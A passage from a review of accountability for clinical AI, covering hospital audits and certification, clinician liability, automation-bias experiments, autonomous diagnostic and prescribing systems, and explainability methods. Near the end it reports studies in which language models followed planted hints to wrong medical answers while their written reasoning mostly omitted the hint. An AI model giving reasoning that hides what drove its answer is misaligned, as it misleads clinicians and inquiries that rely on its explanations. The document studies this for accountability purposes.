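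Certification gives hospitals an outside forum to answer to, which they mostly lacked, but its hold over them is weak. Hospitals have strong reasons to keep the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation, which can qualify them for payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. A hospital that fails to obtain the AI certificate faces no other penalty, and one that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

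Other accreditors have followed. URAC, which accredits health organisations, gave its first AI accreditations to three companies, Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The American College of Radiology has announced a programme to evaluate how radiology facilities govern, install and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). This programme could be the most useful of the three for the X-ray software, because its assessors will probably know what a radiology department should be checking.

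England's approach is more compulsory and long predates the current wave of AI. Two NHS standards apply to health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that installs it. The manufacturer and the installing organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and the steps taken to address it, and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

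The pairing addresses the handover that Bagave and colleagues worry about. The manufacturer gives its safety case to the hospital, which has to add the hazards of its own wards and equipment. The portable X-ray machines belong in the hospital's log, and a named clinician would have to explain why they were missing. But the safety officer normally works for the organisation whose safety case she approves, and no outside body has to accept the case before the software goes live. The check remains an internal audit unless a regulator, buyer or court later asks for the safety case.

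### How many US hospitals test their models?

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got models from the company that supplied their health-record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

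Hospitals reported more evaluation the next year. The HHS office for health technology, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after installation. Part of the rise may reflect how each analysis counted hospitals that test only some of their models, so testing for bias may have grown by less than the apparent 30 percentage points.

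Both sets of figures are self-reported by hospitals. A hospital could report that it tests for bias whether it compared results for men and women on one model or ran a full audit programme. Even if every answer is accurate, about a quarter of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 did not check it for bias. The surveys also focus on predictive models, mainly those connected to health records, and provide little information about chatbots or software that writes notes.

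### Do audits turn into paperwork?

Critics of auditing fear that organisations will learn to produce the right documents without changing what they do. This can happen with every mechanism described here. A team can copy last year's hazard log, hold committee meetings that approve everything, and keep monitoring charts that no one opens.

Experience outside healthcare gives the fear some support. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers decide whether their tools are covered. That discretion made it nearly impossible to tell whether an employer without a report had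 no such tool or had one and decided not to audit it.

Raji and colleagues suggest that a checklist should ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, not just tick "yes", and that its questions should refer to failures that have happened elsewhere. This makes an empty answer easier to spot, provided that somebody competent reads it. The hip-fracture audit is a better reply to the critics, because the auditors did not stop at the documents. Their form had no box for Paget's disease, but they saw a pattern in the mistakes and went back to the images.

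Paperwork can also be useful even if nobody acts on it at the time. A hazard log written before an accident records what the hospital knew, and staff can't later change it to suit the outcome. If the log lists the portable machines as a danger but the next column is blank, a court can ask about that specific gap. The objection is therefore strong against audits as a way of preventing harm, but weaker against them as a source of evidence. It is strongest against schemes in which the audited organisation chooses whether to take part, who sees the report and what happens next.

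### Hospitals that cannot afford the checks

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Poorer and independent hospitals are therefore more likely to rely on what the supplier tells them, though their patients may differ most from those in the supplier's tests. Liu and colleagues observe that an audit needs clinical, statistical and computing skills that medical schools don't teach together, and that clinicians with such training are rare in Britain and Australia.

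CHAI and the Joint Commission reply that they designed their schemes with small hospitals in mind. CHAI's chief executive said the guidance should be usable by hospitals "no matter their resource level", and more than 100 organisations, including community health centres, helped write the playbooks (Healthcare Innovation, *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*). Joint Commission leaders said the certification should work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). The first certificate nevertheless went to Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey system that had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*).

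Flexible standards can reduce the cost of committees and policies, but they can't give a small hospital enough tumour cases to test the software. A rural hospital with ten confirmed cases a year would need five years to collect 50, which would still be too few for a conclusive test, and the developer would probably have replaced the software by then. Hospitals of this size could pool their cases, or the developer could test its product on images from each of them and share the results. Pooling works best among hospitals with similar patients and scanners, because a good average across 20 hospitals can hide one where the software fails. Each hospital would still have to watch for signs of trouble in its own department, such as a sudden fall in the number of X-rays the software marks. That check costs little, but someone needs the time to do it and the authority to switch the software off.

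## Who answers for the clinical decision?

However well a hospital tests and monitors its software, somebody still has to decide about each patient. The usual rule is that the clinician who makes the decision answers for it, whatever advice she used. The radiologist signed the report calling the X-ray clear, so a professional board would question her. She could explain that the software had marked nothing, but she would still have to justify her own reading.

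In England, NHS guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision when AI assists. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI, according to an opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

The rule gives the patient a named person to ask, and that person belongs to a profession whose boards already know how to judge a clinical decision. But critics doubt that the rule is fair to the clinician, or that a clinician in this position can protect the patient.

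### Control and understanding

Many philosophers accept two conditions for moral responsibility, which Habli and colleagues trace to Aristotle. The control condition requires that a person had control over the decision, unless she lost it through recklessness. The epistemic condition requires that she understood the decision and its likely consequences, unless her ignorance came from negligence. For example, a radiologist who never opened the software's instructions could not plead ignorance of a weakness described in them.

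Habli and colleagues apply the conditions to the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis. It uses 48 items from a patient's electronic record to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. The doctor can reject a recommendation, so she meets both conditions for the final choice. But she cannot change how the system arrives at its recommendation, or be sure that it reflects her goals.

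For example, no record captures the fluid a patient loses through skin and breath, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much. It might also accept an extremely abnormal blood result when a doctor would suspect a faulty sample.

An attentive doctor would catch these errors, but Habli and colleagues argue that the system adds little if she works out her own answer every time. If she accepts its advice blindly, she gives up control and understanding.

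This dilemma does not apply equally to all clinical uses of AI. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The radiologists did not repeat all of the software's work or accept all of its results. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when clinicians can check its output easily, as when they look at a marked spot on an image. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why the dilemma is more serious for a sepsis dose than for a mammogram.

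Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody robustly meets the two conditions for the AI's own decisions, including developers and safety engineers, who cannot foresee every clinical situation. However, Habli and colleagues use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably. Under Bovens's definition, a forum can demand an explanation from someone who turns out to be blameless, so people can still be accountable when nobody is morally responsible. The two conditions matter more when the forum reaches its judgment. A board should not penalize the radiologist for a weakness that the developer never disclosed, but it can still ask her how she read the image.

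### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb liability that belongs partly to those who designed, approved and installed a system, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, which left the driver no time to react. A radiologist has more time to check an AI system's output, but a heavy workload can reduce that check to a glance.

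Marks & Clerk report that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, argues that a clinician who rejects good AI advice could be accused of negligence, while one who follows bad advice becomes the obvious target for a claim. The cardiologist in the Jordanian interviews described the same dilemma.

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated consultations in diabetes care and obstetrics, in which experienced NHS clinicians saw actors playing patients and used mock AI tools of several designs. Clinicians and patient representatives agreed that the clinician would be liable if the patient came to harm. One clinician would not put their professional registration "on the line" for the model's statistics. However, an Alan Turing Institute survey cited in the paper found that only 30% of doctors clearly understood who was responsible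 for a mistaken decision made with AI. Clinicians may expect to be blamed even when they are unsure what the rules are.

The participants generally preferred a tool that gave them relevant figures, such as the risk of a complication, and made no recommendation. The white paper therefore advises hospitals to avoid tools that recommend treatment until the UK reforms its product liability law. The project was funded by the Medical Protection Society's foundation, which had an interest in protecting doctors. The advice would also do little for the radiologist, because her software only marks spots on an image and she is just as exposed to liability when it marks nothing.

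*Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Choudhury, 2022) draws on a survey of 265 American clinicians, among whom fear of being held accountable for faulty AI was a significant obstacle to using it. Some wanted manufacturers to take full responsibility, while others wanted patients to sign waivers. A waiver is hard to justify if clinicians are excused because they have too little control over the software and too little knowledge of it, since patients have the least of both.

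### The argument for joint accountability

Bagave and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the control and epistemic conditions. Their argument has four steps, of which the third is largely implicit:

1. An AI affects a clinician's decision even when it only advises her, because using it takes training, thought and time.
2. The clinician cannot fully understand the AI's output, because the model is opaque.
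3. People whose work influences a decision in this way should answer for it.
4. The clinician and the AI team should therefore answer for the decision jointly.

Experiments support the first step, at least for the effect on decisions. The second is true of most machine-learning models, but a clinician may not need to understand how a model works if she knows when it tends to fail, just as she prescribes many drugs without fully understanding how they work.

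The third step is the weak one because influence alone is too broad a test. Someone who writes a radiology textbook influences thousands of reports but doesn't have to answer for them. A laboratory that reports the wrong potassium level influences the treatment more directly and must answer for the test result. It would not normally have to justify the doctor's choice of drug, because it never met the patient and had no say in the choice. Influence therefore supports a duty to answer for one's own contribution, if one had some control over it and owed the patient or clinician some care. The developer of the X-ray software meets these conditions, so it should explain why its model misses nodules behind the heart. It has nothing useful to add about whether the radiologist compared the image with the patient's earlier X-rays.

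"Joint accountability" can mean two things. In the stronger version, the clinician and the AI team both answer for the whole decision. In the weaker version, each must explain their own part to the same forum. Bagave and colleagues' argument supports the weaker version, but they do not choose between the two, and they acknowledge that how much accountability the actors can share needs further discussion.

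Different causes of the missed tumour show where a common forum would help.

| What happened | Who can explain it | Has anyone clearly failed in a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knew that the software missed nodules behind the heart and left this out of the instructions | Developer | Yes, the developer |
| The instructions described the weakness, but the radiologist had not read them | Radiologist, and the hospital that trained her | Yes, the radiologist, and perhaps the hospital |
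| The radiologist searched less carefully because the software had marked nothing | Radiologist, developer and hospital together | Hard to say |
| The nodule was so faint that most experts would have missed it | Radiologist and developer | No |

Separate forums can handle the first two cases. In the third, a professional board would hear only about the radiologist's lapse, and a device regulator would hear only that the software had performed within its stated error rate, so neither would learn that the combination was dangerous. A hearing that covers both should also include the hospital, because it set the radiologist's workload.

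### Sharing duties or dividing them

Bagave and colleagues expect joint accountability to ease tension between clinicians and developers, improve communication and reduce scapegoating. They also cite an argument that making developers legally accountable for AI decisions could cause conflict between institutions and turn them against AI. They note that some researchers instead want to close the accountability gap by dividing responsibilities clearly among those involved. Several of the clinicians in Jordan wanted this too.

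Medicine has some experience of both approaches. American courts once treated the surgeon as "captain of the ship", liable for the mistakes of everyone in the operating theatre. Most states have since abandoned or narrowed this doctrine, as nurses, anaesthetists and hospitals came to answer for their own work. Bagave and colleagues describe a more recent view that groups of healthcare providers share accountability, because individual contributions are difficult to separate in a complex system. Under that view, a team reviews an error together instead of looking for the last person who touched the patient.

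People can also do a task less well when they share it. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Observers in an Australian children's hospital found that nurses nearly always complied, but that the second nurse rarely worked out the dose independently and usually already knew the first nurse's answer. These compulsory checks did not measurably reduce errors. Doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors, although these nurses may have been more careful anyway. A radiologist who sees the software's marks before forming her own view is in much the same position as the second nurse.

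Nurses sharing a drug round differ from a hospital and a software company, so the comparison shows only that adding a second checker does not guarantee that a second check takes place. But it gives a reason to prefer divided duties within a shared review, where each actor has written tasks before anything goes wrong and all of them explain themselves together afterwards. For the third case in the table, the division must also assign someone to find out how radiologists perform with and without the software. The hospital is best placed to do this because it employs the radiologists and holds the images.

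### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Clinicians can act as a safeguard only if they notice when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists believed an AI had made the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

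Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was correct, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez points out that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in real products and that no patient was at risk. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't show how often this happens at work.

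Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. In cases where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the AI.

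In the X-ray case, the software marked nothing, and the closest evidence comes from an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews. Ten NHS breast screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed the cancer, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that an unmarked image can make a reader less vigilant. An investigator would have reason to ask whether this happened to the radiologist.

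Written advice from chatbots raises the same problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

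The doctors in the trial were trained and free to ignore the advice, but they still followed some of it when it was wrong. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether training helped.

An investigator should be careful about blaming the AI when a doctor makes the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it still did so 38.8% of the time, because hard cases mislead both doctors and AI. The difference could have been due to chance. Overall, the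 assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. However, one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up.

### When advice helps

How the AI's advice is designed seems to matter a great deal. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 American doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, against 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then adapted GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed. The 70 doctors in their trial scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

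In the group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Scores can therefore improve on average even when some patients would have done better without the AI.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI's. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first. If a hospital log shows that "the AI agreed", an investigator needs to know who answered first, because the AI may have done little more than repeat what the doctor had told it.

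Another design gives doctors a warning with each recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The result is encouraging, but if the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

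All of these experiments used invented patients, stored images or test conditions, but a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya tested a language model in ordinary care. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant built into the records system, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. ReachMD reports that the assistant improved the quality of decisions and documentation, but that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant. The clinical officers kept full responsibility throughout. The trial offers some reassurance about safety, though two weeks is too short to reveal a missed cancer.

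### Losing the skill to disagree

A clinician who relies on AI for years may become less able to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

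The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. It also covers only one procedure in one country, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts. A randomised trial of 685 patients found that AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for a gain that large, if the AI is always available and works on every patient. If the hospital also relies on its doctors to catch the AI's errors, it has to measure how well they perform without the AI.

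### What Article 14 asks of the human overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on overseers who are aware of automation bias and can override the system. The experiments suggest that awareness and the power to override are not enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had both and still followed wrong advice.

A radiologist can also override the software only when it produces an output she can reject. She can dismiss a spot it marks, but if it marks nothing, she can only search the whole image as though the software were absent. An interface could help by making her record her own reading before showing her the marks, although this would give up some of the time saved.

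Article 14 leaves room for such measures. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the developer can build the measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. A notified body could therefore ask the developer of the X-ray software for a study of radiologists using it, including cases where it misses a nodule, though the Act does not expressly require one. If the developer instead offered a training module and an "ignore" button, the evidence would give an assessor good grounds to find these inadequate.

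The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Deployers generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. Medicine has no equivalent rule. Requiring two radiologists for every X-ray would cancel the savings that led many hospitals to buy the software, but a hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of unmarked images. It could also use the sample to estimate how many nodules both the first radiologist and the software missed.

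Article 14 therefore supports accountability for the product's design more than for the clinical decision. A developer can comply fully while the radiologist remains the only person who answers for the missed tumour. The Act's duty on hospitals to give overseers competence, training and support makes this somewhat fairer to the radiologist. But if routine use of AI erodes staff's ability to work without it, training them once at installation will not keep them competent.

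### Laws that reserve decisions to people

Some laws go further and prohibit software from making certain decisions. American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Since January 2025, California has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. Texas passed a similar ban in 2025. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial on these grounds personally and use independent judgment.

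California's rule allows insurers to let software approve care. This is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated.

Two lawsuits show what these laws are meant to prevent. In Minnesota, families of patients insured by UnitedHealth allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing-home care. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage. The families allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but very few patients appeal, so this figure is weak evidence about unchallenged denials.

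In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The company could therefore have to explain how it decides, even though no AI-specific law applied to these denials.

The other case concerns the insurer Cigna, whose doctors did sign the denials. The patients allege that software flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses, and that the doctors then rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says the software is a simple sorting tool and not AI. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to go ahead.

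If the allegation is true, requiring a doctor to make the decision would have changed little, because every denial already had a doctor's name on it. California's and Arizona's laws are meant to prevent this by requiring reviewers to consider the individual patient, but a regulator can enforce that only by examining how reviewers work. The time they spend on each case and the share of software recommendations they reject would be useful evidence. A reviewer who agrees with the software 99.9% of the time may have excellent software or may not be reading the files, and the regulator could find out which by checking a sample of those files.

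The same problem arises in European law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The court was not ruling on medicine, but by analogy, a medical score might fall under Article 22 if a doctor always follows it, even if she signs the final decision.

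Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy on its own, with fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Like the insurance laws, the law ensures that a licensing board has a professional to question.

### Systems that act without a clinician

With other products, no clinician decides each case. In 2018, the FDA authorised software that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist. Staff in a general clinic take the photographs, and no eye doctor reviews them. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 900 people, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease, missing about 13 in every 100, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

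There is also an autonomous product for chest X-rays. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE marking for software that issues reports without a radiologist on X-rays it classifies as normal. Lawton and colleagues observe that such systems can so far take on only a small part of the workload. If the software in the missed-tumour case had worked this way, no professional would have looked at the image before the patient received her result.

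The developer answers to a regulator for the error rate, which is a product-level matter, and each patient's result follows from the product. But people still make decisions about individual patients. Someone chose to offer this patient the automated test, perhaps overlooking symptoms that called for a full examination, and someone had to act on the result. The patient can also still ask why the system cleared her. The error rate does not explain this, because it would be the same whether her disease was barely visible or obvious in the photograph. The developer would have to retrieve the image, have an expert examine it and find out whether the system failed in a way that could affect others. Accountability at the decision level remains if somebody has a duty to do this, with the developer replacing the clinician as the main actor.

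For retinal screening, Digital Diagnostics, which makes the authorised system, has accepted much of this role. It has said that it takes responsibility for the system's results and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. Insurance alone does not make a developer accountable, and no medical board can discipline Digital Diagnostics, because the company holds no medical licence.

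Utah has gone further, from diagnosis to prescribing. In January 2026, the state announced a trial with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medicines, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The AI asks the patient about symptoms and other medicines, then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI could act alone in that class.

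Renewals are a cautious place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug. They still require judgment, since a dose that was safe last year may be dangerous if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated. The initial review could also miss rare errors. If doctors found no serious mistakes among 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80, or about 120 a year for a class of drug with 10,000 annual renewals.

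Doctronic has agreed to answer for the AI in the trial. It took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI, and it reports to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for companies while they test new products. The office meets Bovens's definition of a forum because it can question the company and end the arrangement, but it supervises the trial as a whole. A patient harmed by one renewal could complain to the state or sue the company. If a doctor had made the same mistake, the patient could also take the case to a licensing board, which would examine that single decision and could take away the doctor's right to prescribe.

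## Does explaining an AI's output make the decision accountable?

A licensing board that reviews a single decision will ask the clinician for her reasons. If an AI influenced her, some of those reasons come from a model that may contain millions of numbers. Explainability methods are meant to turn the model's calculations into something a person can read. Bagave and colleagues assign these methods to the decision level, but they call explainability "only a tool" and do not specify what an explanation should contain in each case.

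*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy, whether an output is right, from faithfulness, whether the explanation reflects how the model produced it. A model can give the right diagnosis with a false explanation of how it got there, and readers may not notice because the explanation can be medically sound. Some of the work that Bagave and colleagues cite evaluates explanations by whether experts agree with them, which tests only plausibility. If software identified a collapsed lung from the patient's chest drain, an explanation that described the edge of the lung would be false, but most radiologists would accept it.

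### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. The simplest method covers one small square of the X-ray at a time and runs the software again. Suppose the software gives an X-ray a nodule score of 0.82. Covering most squares hardly changes the score, but covering one near the top of the right lung lowers it to 0.30, so that square is coloured red. Faster methods such as Grad-CAM estimate each region's influence from the model's internal calculations.

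The covering method shows that the model's score depended on that square, but not what in the square mattered. The square might contain a nodule, part of a rib and the end of a drain. Some of the faster methods are unreliable even about location. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced models' learned numbers with random ones and found that some popular methods, though not Grad-CAM, still produced much the same picture. Those methods were largely tracing outlines in the image.

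Heat maps are least useful when the software marks nothing, as with the missed tumour. The radiologist would see no colour over the tumour, which she could already infer from the missing mark.

### Feature attributions

SHAP, a common method for explaining predictions based on patient records, divides a prediction among the pieces of information that went into it. Suppose a sepsis model uses only heart rate and lactate, a blood measurement that often rises in sepsis. It predicts an average risk of 10% for patients on a ward and 48% for one patient. SHAP has to divide the extra 38 percentage points between her two measurements. The model would predict 30% from her lactate alone and 16% from her heart rate alone, so each measurement's contribution depends on which one the model receives first.

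| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 points | 18 points |
| Heart rate first | 32 points | 6 points |
| Average | 26 points | 12 points |

SHAP reports the averages, which add up to 38. This averaging rule comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of inputs, so the software usually estimates the averages. Another method, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the outputs.

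Attributions describe the model's behaviour only relative to a chosen comparison. If the hospital compared this patient with intensive-care patients whose average risk was 35%, there would be only 13 points to divide. The figures also do not describe her illness, so lactate's 26 points do not mean that a drug to lower her lactate would make her safer.

A faithful attribution can also miss the most important fault. For Optum's algorithm, it could have correctly shown that past insurance claims drove a patient's score, but this would not have revealed that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

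### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If a sepsis alarm sounds when predicted risk exceeds 40%, the explanation might be that it would have stayed silent had the patient's lactate been 2.5 instead of 4. Anyone with access to the model can enter 2.5 and check. A counterfactual that passes is true of the model but may be incomplete. A lower heart rate might also have kept the alarm silent, and a hospital that chooses which counterfactual to report can pick whichever suits it. Counterfactuals are harder for images because someone has to produce, for example, a realistic version of an X-ray without the nodule, usually with a second AI that may alter other parts of the image.

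Counterfactuals are especially useful for contesting an output. If a nurse knows that the blood sample was faulty, she can use a counterfactual to check whether the faulty result set off the alarm.

### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps read like a colleague's explanation, but the model generates both the steps and the answer by predicting text, and the answer does not necessarily depend on the steps.

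Researchers test a model's explanation by changing a detail in the question and checking whether the reasoning and the answer change too. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a small model correctly named the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model's reasoning still discussed the acute form. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, with edits that reversed a symptom's severity, negated a finding or changed the patient's age or sex. Among models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits left the answer unchanged and went unmentioned in the reasoning.

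Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good doctor also might not mention a patient's sex when it is irrelevant. It is harder to excuse that the models' accuracy stayed about the same when their written steps were corrupted or when they were asked to answer without any steps. Most of these models were small and far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

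Afolabi and colleagues tested three stronger models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. The models quoted a passage from the question at each step of their reasoning. When the researchers blanked out a quoted passage, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This proves little by itself, since an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis.

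The second test is more worrying. When given a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor could therefore have read medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint.

*Is chain-of-thought really not explainability?*, whose title responds to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. That may be true, since every explanation leaves something out, but the omission matters for accountability. In a hospital, the hint might be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter, and an inquiry would need to know that the letter had determined the AI's answer.

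### Do explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model?

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

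Participants judged two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a systematically biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and the table shows how their accuracy changed with it.

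| AI model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little or not at all. Even the top of that range would not have made up for the harm. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. A coloured patch on an X-ray is a poor way to show that a model is reacting to age.

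The experiment covered one style of explanation and used written cases. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In one study, neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and only slightly more, 88.5%, when they also saw a heat map.

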